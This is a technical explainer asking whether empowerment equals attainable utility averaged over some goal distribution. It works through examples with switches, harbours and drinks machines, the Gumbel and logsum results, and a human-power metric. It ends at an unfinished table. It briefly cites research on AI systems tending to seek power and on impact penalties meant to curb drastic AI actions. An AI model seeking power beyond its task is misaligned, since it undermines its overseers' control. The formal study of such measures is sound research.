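# Is Empowerment the Same as the Ability to Achieve Goals Drawn from Some Hidden Distribution?

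## What are the two measures, and what would it mean for them to be equal?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. Its formula doesn't include a goal, so a situation scores high whenever the agent's actions there can reliably produce many different results, regardless of their value. Attainable utility measures how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation. To get a general score for a situation, one averages attainable utility over a probability distribution of goals. Both measures are meant to capture the everyday idea of having options. The mathematical question is whether some distribution of goals, perhaps one that nobody has written down, makes average attainable utility equal to empowerment.

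There are reasons to suspect that empowerment is the same as the ability to achieve goals drawn from a hidden distribution. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains empowerment with a goalkeeper who faces a penalty kick, knows nothing about the kicker, and so stands in the middle of the goal. The example illustrates control, but it can equally be described in terms of goals. The keeper will soon want to be at one particular spot, does not yet know which, and picks the position that serves best on average. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) states the general conjecture as the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis": an agent that seeks empowerment, with no task in view, will behave in ways that help with a range of tasks. Heitzig and Potham (2026), who want AI systems to protect the power of the humans around them, object in *A Fair Objective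 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that empowerment has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. A goal distribution that reproduced empowerment would answer this objection.

### Channels and bits

An agent in state s can take any of several actions a, each of which may be a single button press or a whole plan, and some outcome x follows. The same action can lead to different outcomes, so each action has a probability for each outcome, p(x|a). The table of these probabilities, with one row per action, is called the channel of that state. The term comes from telecommunications, since one can imagine the agent as a sender who encodes a message in its choice of action, and an observer who tries to read the message from the outcome alone.

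Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|A), is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the action. If every button merely triggers a fair coin toss, knowing the button leaves the full 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference:

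I(A;X) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Mutual information is the average number of bits the outcome provides about the action. If a lamp always follows its switch, and a person sets the switch up or down with equal chance, the mutual information is 1 bit. For the buttons that trigger a coin toss, it is 0.

Mutual information depends on how often someone chooses each action, as well as on how the world responds. Someone who sets the same switch up nine times in ten produces only 0.47 bits, because the lamp is so predictable that an observer learns little from seeing it. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all probability distributions over the actions, so it doesn't depend on the person's habits. For the lamp, it is 1 bit, reached by setting the switch up half the time.

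One more quantity comes up again and again. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

If a lamp is certain to be on, the divergence of that outcome distribution from a fifty-fifty forecast is 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Swapping the two makes the divergence infinite, because the forecast now gives zero probability to something that happens half the time, so "distance" is a loose word for it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) writes mutual information as an average of such divergences. Mutual information is the average divergence of a single action's outcome distribution from the blend of all the actions' outcome distributions, weighted by how often the agent uses each action. For the lamp, "certainly on" and "certainly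 off" each diverge from the fifty-fifty blend by 1 bit, so the average is again 1 bit.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Their paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* objects that designers of adaptive systems have to invent and adjust a new utility function for every system and task. They wanted a single function that was universal, with the same definition for a bacterium and a chimpanzee, and local, so that an agent could compute it without a long history or a view of the whole world. Their reasons were biological. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, argues that death is too sparse a signal for evolution to teach an animal what to do in each situation, and that some internal guide could supply the missing feedback. It lists what such a guide might track: sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees, money in a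 bank account. These have little in common except that more of each means more options. Othello players had already found a cruder version of the principle, called mobility, which is the number of moves open to a player.

Simply counting actions does not work, though. A hundred actions that all lead to the same result give no control at all, and an action with a random result gives less control than one with a certain result. Channel capacity handles both problems, because copies of an action add nothing to it and noise lowers it. So Klyubin and colleagues let the agent carry out any sequence of n actions and defined its empowerment as the capacity of the channel from that sequence to what the agent's sensor reads at the end:

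E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Xₙ)

Here Xₙ is the outcome after n steps. Today it is usually taken to be the state of the world itself, which assumes that the sensor captures everything. Empowerment can be quite different if the sensor captures less. In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent walks on an infinite grid that contains a box it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits in every cell. If it also senses the box's position, its empowerment rises near the box, up to 7.79 bits, even though the world is the same. So although empowerment contains no goals, someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different.

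The 2005 formula leaves the starting state implicit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, made it explicit and noted that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum generally changes from one state to the next. That distribution only serves to score the state. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent seeking empowerment does not follow this distribution when it acts. The agent works out what it could do and then goes where it could do the most. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The original definition also requires the agent to commit to its whole action sequence in advance. Later versions let it react along the way, often through labelled policies called skills.

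### Attainable utility

The other measure comes from Alexander Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which is about how to keep an AI system from doing drastic things in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Turner proposed penalising the system for changing its ability to achieve goals in general, and called this ability attainable utility. He explains it by distinguishing the dollars a person has from the dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. He also lists empowerment among the things that impact is "not quite" about.

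A year later, in *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) identified attainable utility with the optimal value function from reinforcement learning, which gives the highest expected total reward an agent can collect from a state under a given reward function. They also drew their goals at random, by default thirty reward functions at a time. Their penalty adds up the absolute change on each goal instead of averaging the goals into one score for a state, so an action that helps with one goal and hurts another by the same amount is still penalised, even though the average is unchanged. The average itself appears in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) as "average optimal value", along with a normalised version called POWER.

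In the notation used for empowerment above, with u for a goal (a utility for each outcome) and D for the distribution of goals, the average is

AU_D(s) = average over u drawn from D of [ max over a of Σ p(x|a) u(x) ]

First, a goal is drawn at random. The agent learns the goal and picks the action with the highest expected utility for it. The state's score is the average of that expected utility over the draws. If the agent had to act before learning its goal, the maximum would move outside the average, and the agent would pick the single action that does best on average across goals. Its other options would then add no value. So the goal may be hidden from whoever scores the state, but the agent must know it when it acts.

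The formula covers rewards that arrive along the way as well as a single final outcome. Turner and colleagues write a policy's value as the discounted time it spends in each state multiplied by the reward there, and these visit frequencies replace p(x|a).

E(s) and AU_D(s) both depend on the state s only through its channel from actions to outcomes. More specifically, they depend only on the reachable set, which contains every outcome distribution the agent can bring about from s, including mixtures. Adding a copy of an action therefore changes neither measure. Letting the agent choose between two actions by tossing a coin also changes neither, because for any goal one of the two actions does at least as well as the toss, and the toss doesn't raise capacity. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the actions. Duplicate actions can't cause this problem,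 but changing what counts as one step does alter n-step empowerment.

### A switch that works and a switch that jams

The smallest interesting case is a two-way switch that always works. Up turns the lamp on, down turns it off, and the outcome is the lamp's final state. Empowerment is 1 bit. If the switch is jammed so that the lamp stays off whatever the agent does, empowerment is 0.

Attainable utility depends on D. Suppose D picks one of two single-outcome goals, "lamp on" or "lamp off", with equal chance, and each is worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise. With the working switch, the agent always succeeds and scores 1. With the jammed switch, it succeeds only when D picks "off", so it scores 1/2 on average. Now suppose instead that D gives each outcome its own random utility, uniform between 0 and 1. The working switch lets the agent choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, while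 the jammed switch leaves it with one draw, which averages 1/2. In a third distribution, "on" and "off" are again equally likely goals, but success is worth 1 and failure is worth −1. The agent then averages 1 with the working switch and 0 with the jammed one.

| State | Empowerment | AU, single-outcome goals | AU, uniform random utilities | AU, win 1 or lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working switch | 1 bit | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
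| Jammed switch | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last column matches empowerment exactly in both states, with the same D. It is the single-outcome column with every goal stretched and shifted (double the utility, subtract 1). Multiplying every goal in any D by a positive constant and adding another constant changes AU_D in the same way in every state, so any straight-line conversion between the two measures can be built into the goals. But a match in two states proves very little, because a straight line passes through any two points and every distribution in the table puts the two switches in the right order.

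### Four meanings of "equal"

"Empowerment is attainable utility under some goals" can mean at least four things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The number claim is that E(s) = AU_D(s) in every state. E is measured in bits and AU_D in utility, but the two can be equal because utility has no natural unit and the choice of D can set one.

The ranking claim is that E(s) = f(AU_D(s)) for some strictly increasing function f. For any finite collection of states, this means that the two measures rank the states identically, ties included. If f is a straight line, rescaling and shifting the goals makes the two measures equal, so the ranking claim is strictly weaker than the number claim only when f has to be nonlinear, like a logarithm.

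The bound claim is that one measure guarantees a minimum or a maximum of the other. Several recent theorems have this form, but a bound does not imply that the two measures rank states in the same order. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to randomly drawn rewards, then show two states that empowerment and adaptation rank in opposite orders. They call their theorem "a lower bound, not a ranking result". Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, link empowerment to a measure of goal attainment by a chain of inequalities. In their simulations the inequalities held in every state, yet the measures agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Heitzig and Potham also give a bound, showing that their goal-based measure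 of power is never below empowerment for a one-shot choice by a fully rational person who might want any single outcome.

The behaviour claim can be read in two ways. It can compare an agent that maximises E with one that maximises AU_D, or with agents that each pursue some goal from D. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises empowerment climbs to the top, where every route down is open, and stays there. An agent with a destination on the eastern slope may pass over the top but does not stop there.

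Even on the first reading, equal rankings do not ensure equal behaviour when the agent has to gamble. Suppose three states have empowerment 0, 1 and 2 bits, and some D gives them attainable utilities of 1, 2 and 4, so the rankings agree. The agent must choose between the middle state for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. Average empowerment is 1 bit either way, so an agent that maximises it is indifferent. Average attainable utility is 2 for the middle state and 2.5 for the toss, so an agent that maximises it chooses the toss. Conversely, two agents can make the same choices in a particular world while their scores disagree almost everywhere, as long as both measures rank the same option highest at each choice.

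The number claim and the ranking claim both require D to be the same in every state. Otherwise, one could choose a D for each state that makes attainable utility equal empowerment. For example, if a state has an empowerment of 1.7 bits, let D contain one goal that assigns utility 1.7 to every outcome. Attainable utility is then 1.7 regardless of what the agent can do. Banning such flat goals does not help, because one can start from any distribution and add a constant to its goals until the average is right. The same method could make attainable utility match any other quantity, such as room temperature, so the mere existence of matching goals is uninformative. A rule that derived each state's goals from its channel might still be informative.

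If D is fixed, the same distribution has to fit every state, and it can fail to do so. Researchers usually fix D. Ji and colleagues draw rewards from one distribution for every state, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the distribution of goals before the interaction starts. There is still a great deal of freedom in choosing D. Turner and colleagues point out that if D puts all its weight on the goal of being in a dead end, the dead end gets the highest possible POWER of any state, even though an agent there has no choices left and its empowerment is zero.

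## When every action has a certain result, which goals reproduce empowerment?

The search for a fixed goal distribution is easiest in a world without chance, where every action or plan leads to exactly one outcome. The probabilities p(x|a) are then all ones and zeros, and all that matters about a state is which outcomes the agent can reach from it. Let n be the number of those outcomes. Empowerment depends only on n, so attainable utility can match it only if it also depends only on n and rises with n at the right rate.

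### Empowerment is the logarithm of a count

Salge and colleagues derived the formula, and Ji and colleagues restate it with a short proof. Once one knows the action, nothing about the outcome remains uncertain, so H(X|A) is 0 and the mutual information is simply H(X). The entropy of a quantity with n possible values is at most log₂ n, and it reaches that maximum when all the values are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one plan for each outcome and using each of these plans with probability 1/n. Therefore

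E(s) = log₂ n

The number of plans can be much larger than n, as it is on the infinite grid from the 2005 experiments. An agent that can step in four directions or stand still has 5⁵ = 3,125 plans of five steps, but these end in only 61 different cells. The logarithm of 61 is 5.93, the figure that Klyubin and colleagues reported for an agent that senses only its own position.

Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), reach the same result by counting paths, and point out that choosing plans uniformly doesn't generally maximize the information in the outcome. Suppose an agent moves up or down one rung of a ladder, twice. It has four plans but only three possible endpoints, because up-down and down-up both return it to its starting rung. If it uses all four plans equally often, it ends there half the time, and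 the outcome carries 1.5 bits. It reaches the full log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if it uses up-down and down-up each half as often as up-up or down-down.

### Goals that name a single outcome

Now let D pick one of the N outcomes in the whole world, each with probability 1/N, and let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The agent succeeds whenever the chosen outcome is among the n it can reach. Its attainable utility is therefore n/N, and

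log₂(N × AU_D(s)) = log₂ n = E(s)

The ranking claim is thus true for these goals in every state, and an exact formula converts one measure into the other. But the formula contains a logarithm, so the number claim fails once states differ enough. Going from one outcome to two and going from two to four each raise empowerment by 1 bit, but they raise attainable utility by 1/N and 2/N respectively. Stretching or shifting the goals cannot make those two increases in attainable utility equal.

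### Goals that give every outcome a random utility

Suppose instead that D assigns each outcome its own utility, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent sees the utilities and chooses the best outcome it can reach, so AU_D(s) is the expected maximum of n draws. If F(t) is the probability that one draw is at most t, then the maximum is at most t with probability F(t)ⁿ.

If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, F(t)ⁿ is tⁿ, and the average maximum of n draws is n/(n+1). This gives 1/2 for the jammed switch (n = 1) and 2/3 for the working switch (n = 2). Turner and colleagues use the same two numbers in their example.

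The expected maximum of n exponential draws with an average of 1 is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The draws can be pictured as the lifetimes, in years, of n light bulbs. The first bulb fails after 1/n years on average. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so the remaining bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(n−1) years on average. Adding up these waits until the last bulb fails gives the sum.

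The decisive case is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of a year. Its formula is F(t) = exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Raising this to the nth power gives

F(t)ⁿ = exp(−n e⁻ᵗ) = exp(−e^−(t − ln n))

which is the original distribution moved to the right by ln n. The best of n Gumbel draws behaves exactly like a single draw with ln n added to it. A single draw averages 0.577 (Euler's constant), so

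AU_D(s) = ln n + 0.577

This is empowerment in nats plus a constant. Subtracting 0.577 from every utility and then dividing by ln 2 (0.693) makes attainable utility equal log₂ n, which is empowerment in bits. With these goals, the number claim holds in every state with the same D. So when results are certain and goals concern only the final outcome, empowerment is the average ability to achieve goals drawn from a particular distribution.

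This table compares the measures for states with 1, 2, 4 and 8 reachable outcomes. The single-outcome column assumes a world with N = 8. The last column uses a power-law distribution, in which a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1.

| n | Empowerment (bits) | Single-outcome | Uniform | Gaussian | Gumbel | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
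| 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.564 | 1.270 | 1.500 | 2.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 1.029 | 1.963 | 2.083 | 3.657 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 1.424 | 2.657 | 2.718 | 5.092 |

Only the Gumbel column rises by the same amount, 0.693, at each doubling. No other distribution gives n independent draws an expected maximum of ln n plus a constant for every whole number n. Let Q(u) be the value below which a fraction u of the draws fall. The expected maximum of n draws is then n times the integral of Q(u)uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The integrals for all n together determine Q, and therefore the distribution.

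In a finite world, fewer values have to match, so other distributions also work. For example, if no state offers more than two outcomes, uniform utilities multiplied by 6 and then reduced by 3 give exactly 0 and 1.

### The same formula in economics

Economists have long used the Gumbel result to value a set of options. Their discrete-choice models describe, for example, a commuter who chooses between a car, a bus and a train. Each alternative i has a utility vᵢ + εᵢ, where the analyst can estimate vᵢ from things like price and travel time, but cannot observe εᵢ. The commuter takes both into account, just as the agent in attainable utility knows its goal when it acts. If the hidden parts are independent Gumbel draws, the commuter's best alternative is worth, on average,

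ln(e^v₁ + … + e^vₙ) + 0.577

*A simple city equilibrium model with an application to teleworking* (2022) gives a step-by-step proof, with the draws shifted so that the constant disappears. Without that shift, when every vᵢ is 0, the sum is n and the formula reduces to ln n + 0.577. *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) gives the formula with an adjustable scale for the hidden part. For n equal options, a scale of 1.44 converts ln n from nats to bits.

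This formula is usually called the logsum. De Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, trace it to work by Neuberger in 1971 and Cochrane in 1975. They credit Williams (1977) with the breakthrough in linking choice models to the benefits people receive, and McFadden (1978, 1981) with the general theory. They used the logsum to assess a proposed high-speed railway between the four main cities of the Randstad in the Netherlands. The additive constant cancels in such work because the analyst compares travellers' situations before and after a project. It also cancels when an agent compares two states.

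There is also an explanation for why a formula about utility should produce a quantity from information theory. Gaudry and Quinet (2012), in *Shannon's measure of information, path averages and the origins of random utility*, start from the probability pᵢ that alternative i turns out to be the best. Under Gumbel draws, ln pᵢ equals vᵢ minus the logsum (leaving out the constant). Averaging this equation over the alternatives, each weighted by pᵢ, and rearranging gives

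logsum = Σ pᵢvᵢ + H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choices in nats. If the train has v = 1 and the bus v = 0, travellers choose the train 73% of the time. The average v of their choices is 0.73, the entropy is 0.58, and the logsum is 1.31. A planner who averaged the v of the two services, weighted by use, would thus undervalue the pair by exactly the entropy. When all the vᵢ are 0, the first term vanishes and the choices spread evenly over the n options, so that the entropy is ln n. An agent with Gumbel goals therefore brings about each reachable outcome equally often, just as the proof for empowerment requires. Any independent, identical draws without ties would spread the choices evenly too, but it takes the Gumbel distribution for the entropy to equal the gain in utility.

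### Why the ranking is safe and the spacing is not

Every column of the table ranks the four states in the same order, because the expected maximum of n independent, identically distributed draws always rises with n, unless every draw has the same value. An additional draw can't lower the maximum, and it has some chance of beating all the others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses this fact to conclude that, in a deterministic world, an agent that looks only one step ahead gets the most POWER by moving to a state with the most successors.

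It also replaces n by 2^E, where E is t-step empowerment, in a conjectured lower bound on POWER for deterministic worlds with a state that the agent can never leave. The bound is a weighted average of the expected value of one draw and the expected maximum of 2^E draws. The expected maximum has a weight of (1−γ)γ^(t−1), the share of discounted time that falls on step t when γ is the discount rate. The idea is that the agent can at least steer towards the best state it can reach at step t, even though rewards also arrive at other times.

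Goals can rank states by empowerment even when the utilities of different outcomes aren't independent. Single-outcome goals rank states correctly, although a utility of 1 for one outcome forces all the others to 0. But treating all outcomes alike is not always enough. Suppose D picks one outcome at random for the agent to avoid and gives every other outcome a utility of 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome scores (N−1)/N on average, and an agent that can reach two or more always scores 1. A state with two reachable outcomes therefore gets the same score as a state with a thousand, although the second has higher empowerment.

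The spacing between states depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how likely very high utilities are. The best of n draws usually lies near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. An exponential draw exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, which equals 1/n at x = ln n. A Gumbel draw has almost the same tail, so the exponential column approaches the Gumbel column as n grows. The difference is about 1/(2n), or 0.06 at n = 8. For a Gaussian draw, the probability shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the maximum grows like the square root of 2 ln n. For a power-law tail, with probability x^(−k), the maximum grows like n^(1/k), where k must be greater than 1 for the average to be finite. For bounded draws, the maximum levels off below their upper limit.

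The spacing between states' values affects whether an agent accepts a gamble. Suppose an agent that doesn't yet know its goal can go to a state with four outcomes, or accept a fair coin toss between a state with two and a state with eight. Average empowerment is 2 bits either way. With uniform utilities, the average attainable utility is 0.800 for the certain state and 0.778 for the toss, so an agent that maximises attainable utility declines the toss. It also declines with Gaussian utilities. It accepts with exponential utilities (2.109 for the toss against 2.083) and with the power law (3.879 against 3.657). With Gumbel utilities it is indifferent, as an agent that maximises empowerment would be.

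For empowerment and for Gumbel goals, the toss is worth as much as a choice among 4 certain outcomes, the geometric mean of 2 and 8. For single-outcome goals the equivalent number is 5, the ordinary average, and for uniform utilities it is 3.5.

### When goals treat outcomes differently

So far D has been symmetric across outcomes. Without that symmetry, the ability to achieve goals may not even rank states in the same order as empowerment. For example, boats from one harbour go to a single island, boats from a second go to two other islands, and boats from a third go to three more. A traveller can choose any boat in their harbour, and every boat reaches its intended island.

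| Harbour | Empowerment (bits) | AU, independent uniform utilities | AU, one favourite island | AU, shared weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One island | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two islands | 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Three islands | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the "favourite island" column, each traveller wants to reach one particular island. Half want the first harbour's only island, 30% want one of the second harbour's two, and 20% want one of the third harbour's three. Attainable utility now ranks the harbours in the opposite order to empowerment.

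A much milder inequality can still matter. Turner's thesis gives an example with three reachable states, two with uniform rewards and one whose reward is at most v with probability v². That third reward has the same distribution as the better of two uniform draws, so the state counts as two uniform ones, and the expected maximum is 4/5, the same as for four states with uniform rewards. If all three rewards had the third one's distribution, the expected maximum would be 6/7, higher than for a state with four uniform-reward successors. Ji and colleagues show that when rewards are uneven, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while the agent gains almost nothing from being able to adapt to the rewards drawn.

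In the last column, each island's utility is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the utilities are correlated. The third harbour's islands lie close together and have the same weather, so a traveller who cares about sunshine values all three equally. Three boats then help no more than one, and the harbour drops from first place to a tie for last. Discrete-choice economists face the same problem when alternatives resemble one another. The nested logit, one of the models in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015), handles it by letting the hidden parts of the utilities be correlated.

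In the harbour example, we could also make the two measures rank the harbours identically again by counting the three neighbouring islands as one outcome. The third harbour's empowerment would then be 0, equal to the first harbour's. But merging the islands requires knowing that travellers care only about the weather, which is information about their goals.

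## When results are uncertain, do single-outcome goals still reproduce it?

When results are certain, an agent can either reach an outcome or not, and single-outcome goals simply count the reachable ones. When chance plays a part, the agent can only make an outcome more or less likely. Suppose again that D picks one of the world's N outcomes, each with probability 1/N, and that success is worth 1. An agent whose goal is outcome x takes the action that makes x most probable. Call its chance of success m(x), the largest p(x|a) over all actions a. Averaging over the goals gives

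AU_D(s) = Z/N, where Z = Σ m(x) = Σ max over a of p(x|a)

Z takes the place of n, the number of reachable outcomes. If results are certain, m(x) is 1 for each reachable outcome and 0 for the others, so Z = n. With noise, Z may not be a whole number. It is at least 1, because the outcome probabilities for any single action add up to 1, and it never exceeds the number of actions or the number of outcomes.

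If a lamp's switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the agent can get "on" or "off" with probability 0.9 each, so Z is 1.8 and log₂ Z is 0.85 bits. Empowerment is only 0.53 bits, because knowing the switch's position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. So the formula from the previous section, log₂(N × AU_D(s)) = E(s), no longer holds as an equality, only as an inequality.

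### Why the sum never falls below empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that log₂ Z is at least E(s) for a single choice by a fully rational agent. A slightly shortened version of their proof uses only entropy and KL divergence. Let the agent choose its actions with any probabilities it likes, and let p(x) be how often outcome x then occurs overall. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the average of −log₂ p(x|a). Since p(x|a) is never larger than m(x),

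H(X|A) ≥ −Σ p(x) log₂ m(x)

Subtracting H(X|A) from H(X) gives the mutual information, so

I(A;X) ≤ Σ p(x) log₂ [m(x)/p(x)]

The m(x) add up to Z, so q(x) = m(x)/Z is a probability distribution. Replacing m(x) with Z × q(x) turns the right-hand side into

log₂ Z − D(p‖q)

KL divergence is never negative, so the mutual information is at most log₂ Z. This holds for every way of choosing actions, including the one that achieves channel capacity, so E(s) ≤ log₂ Z.

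Most of the gap for the lamp comes from the first inequality in the proof. The lamp is sometimes off even though the agent set the switch to "on". These failures don't affect m("off"), because an agent that wants the lamp off would never choose "on". But they lower mutual information, because an observer who sees that the lamp is off can't tell whether the agent intended it.

The gap between log₂ Z and empowerment is often large. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 one-step states with eight actions and five outcomes, drawing each action's outcome probabilities at random. The average log₂ Z was 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment of 0.585 bits.

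### A power metric with an exponent

Log₂ Z is the simplest case of the measure of human power that Heitzig and Potham propose. They start from a person's capability C(g) for each goal g, where a goal is any set of states the person might want to bring about. Capability is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. It depends on a model of how the person behaves, so mistakes lower it. The person's power is

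power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all goals and ζ (zeta) is a number to choose. (This isn't the POWER of Turner and colleagues.) If the person makes one choice, never errs, and might want any single outcome, then C(g) is m(x). Setting ζ to 1 then gives log₂ Z.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. Four of them ensure that power is an increasing function of a sum, to which each goal contributes a separate term f(C). They require that the goals' labels don't matter, that power rises continuously with each capability, that a goal with the same capability in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher, and that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

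The next axiom, reliability preference, requires a person's power to rise if they become less able to attain the harder of two goals and more able, by the same amount, to attain the easier one. The contribution f must therefore curve upward, so that raising a capability from 80% to 90% adds more than raising it from 10% to 20%. Under another axiom, delaying all goals equally, which multiplies every capability by the same factor, must not change how states rank. That leaves only f(C) proportional to C^ζ, because the other candidates, such as a logarithm, have no finite value when a capability is zero. Reliability preference then requires ζ to be above 1, since C^ζ is a straight line at ζ = 1 and curves downward when ζ is smaller.

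The logarithm comes from the seventh axiom, which requires a person's powers in two games to add when the games don't affect each other. When each goal combines a goal from one game with a goal from the other, the capabilities multiply. The sums then multiply too, so only a logarithm makes the powers add.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use an example to illustrate why they want ζ above 1. One person can choose between two certain outcomes, so the sum is 2. Another can choose between two coin tosses, which have four different possible results between them, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. Both sums are 2 when ζ = 1, but the second drops to 1 when ζ = 2. The table adds two situations in which the agent has no control.

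| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of two coin tosses, four different results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One certain outcome, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In these four situations, power with ζ = 1 equals empowerment, and power with ζ = 2 is lower by exactly the noise that remains once one knows the action. More generally, Heitzig and Potham show that power is at least

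max over p(a) of [ I(A;X) − (ζ − 1) H(X|A) ]

which is empowerment with a penalty for noise. The proof is the same as before with m(x)^ζ in place of m(x). In the table, the bound is exact for both values of ζ.

The reliability preference axiom rules out ζ = 1, the value at which power is never below empowerment. With ζ above 1, power can be lower than empowerment, as it is for the choice of two coin tosses. Whether noise should count against a person is a separate question from how much control they have. A person whose lamp is always off and a person whose lamp comes on at random are equally powerless over the lamp, yet with ζ = 2 the second has one bit less power. Heitzig and Potham defend this by treating chance as a rival, "nature", which is powerless in the first case and all-powerful in the second. They favour ζ = 2 because power then ranges from −log₂ k, when nature picks one of k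 outcomes at random, to +log₂ k, when the person picks.

The inequality also requires the person to be fully rational. Suppose a person faces a menu of k options, each leading to a different certain outcome. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of imperfect choice, in which the person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 3 and five options, the person succeeds 83% of the time, and power with ζ = 1 is 2.06 bits, below the empowerment of 2.32 bits. Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, but power with ζ = 2 rises from 1.80 bits for five options to a peak of about 2.40 bits for nineteen, then falls to 1.51 bits for a hundred because the person usually picks the wrong option.

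### The same sum in computer security

Log₂ Z also appears in information theory, where it is called maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) define maximal leakage in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* to measure how much an eavesdropper can learn from a side effect of some secret activity, such as the timing of the packets a computer sends as someone types a password. They divide the eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret after seeing the side effect by the chance of guessing it blind. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of this ratio for whichever secret makes it largest. They prove that it equals log₂ Z, with the secret activity as the action and the side effect as the outcome.

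If an agent picks one of n actions with equal probability, an observer who hasn't seen the outcome guesses the action correctly with probability 1/n. An observer who sees outcome x guesses the action that makes x most probable, and is right with probability Z/n overall. Seeing the outcome therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by Z. The best action for reaching x is also the best guess for someone who sees x, so both calculations use the same table entries.

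Leakage and mutual information both belong to a family of measures named after Robin Sibson. Each member is identified by a number called its *order*. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) notes that order 1 is Shannon's mutual information, and Issa and colleagues show that leakage has infinite order. Both measures compare p(x|a) with a forecast q(x) made without knowing the action. Order 1 averages the logarithm of the ratio p(x|a)/q(x), while infinite order takes the logarithm of the largest ratio that can occur. In each case, q is chosen to make the result as small as possible. An average can't exceed a maximum, which is another way to see why log₂ Z is at least as large as empowerment.

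Issa and colleagues also show that leakage equals mutual information exactly when two conditions hold. All actions that can produce a given outcome must produce it with the same probability, and the total probability of choosing one of those actions must be the same for every outcome. Noisy actions can meet both conditions. Suppose a dial has three positions, and each shows either its own number or the next one around the dial, with equal probability. Then Z is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and empowerment is log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.585 bits, which is exactly log₂ Z.

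Leakage can exceed mutual information by any factor. If the lamp's switch does the wrong thing 49% of the time, leakage (log₂ Z) is 0.0286 bits and empowerment is 0.00029 bits, about a hundred times less. The gap is this large because a slight edge in reaching a goal raises Z in proportion to the edge, but raises empowerment roughly in proportion to the edge squared.

### Two drinks machines

Two machines are enough to show that the two measures don't rank all states alike. An inequality between the measures, however loose, wouldn't show this, because they could still rank every state in the same order.

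Each machine has a tea button and a coffee button. Machine A delivers the drink the agent asked for half the time, and otherwise delivers nothing and lights up a sign that reads "failed". Machine B delivers the right drink 88% of the time, and otherwise silently delivers the other drink. The possible outcomes are tea, coffee and "failed".

For machine A, the agent's best chance of each outcome is 1/2, including "failed", so Z is 1.5. For machine B, the best chances are 0.88, 0.88 and 0, so Z is 1.76. Machine A's empowerment is 0.5 bits, because the outcome identifies the button half the time and provides no information about it otherwise. Machine B's empowerment is 1 bit minus the 0.529 bits of uncertainty from its errors, or 0.471 bits.

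| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
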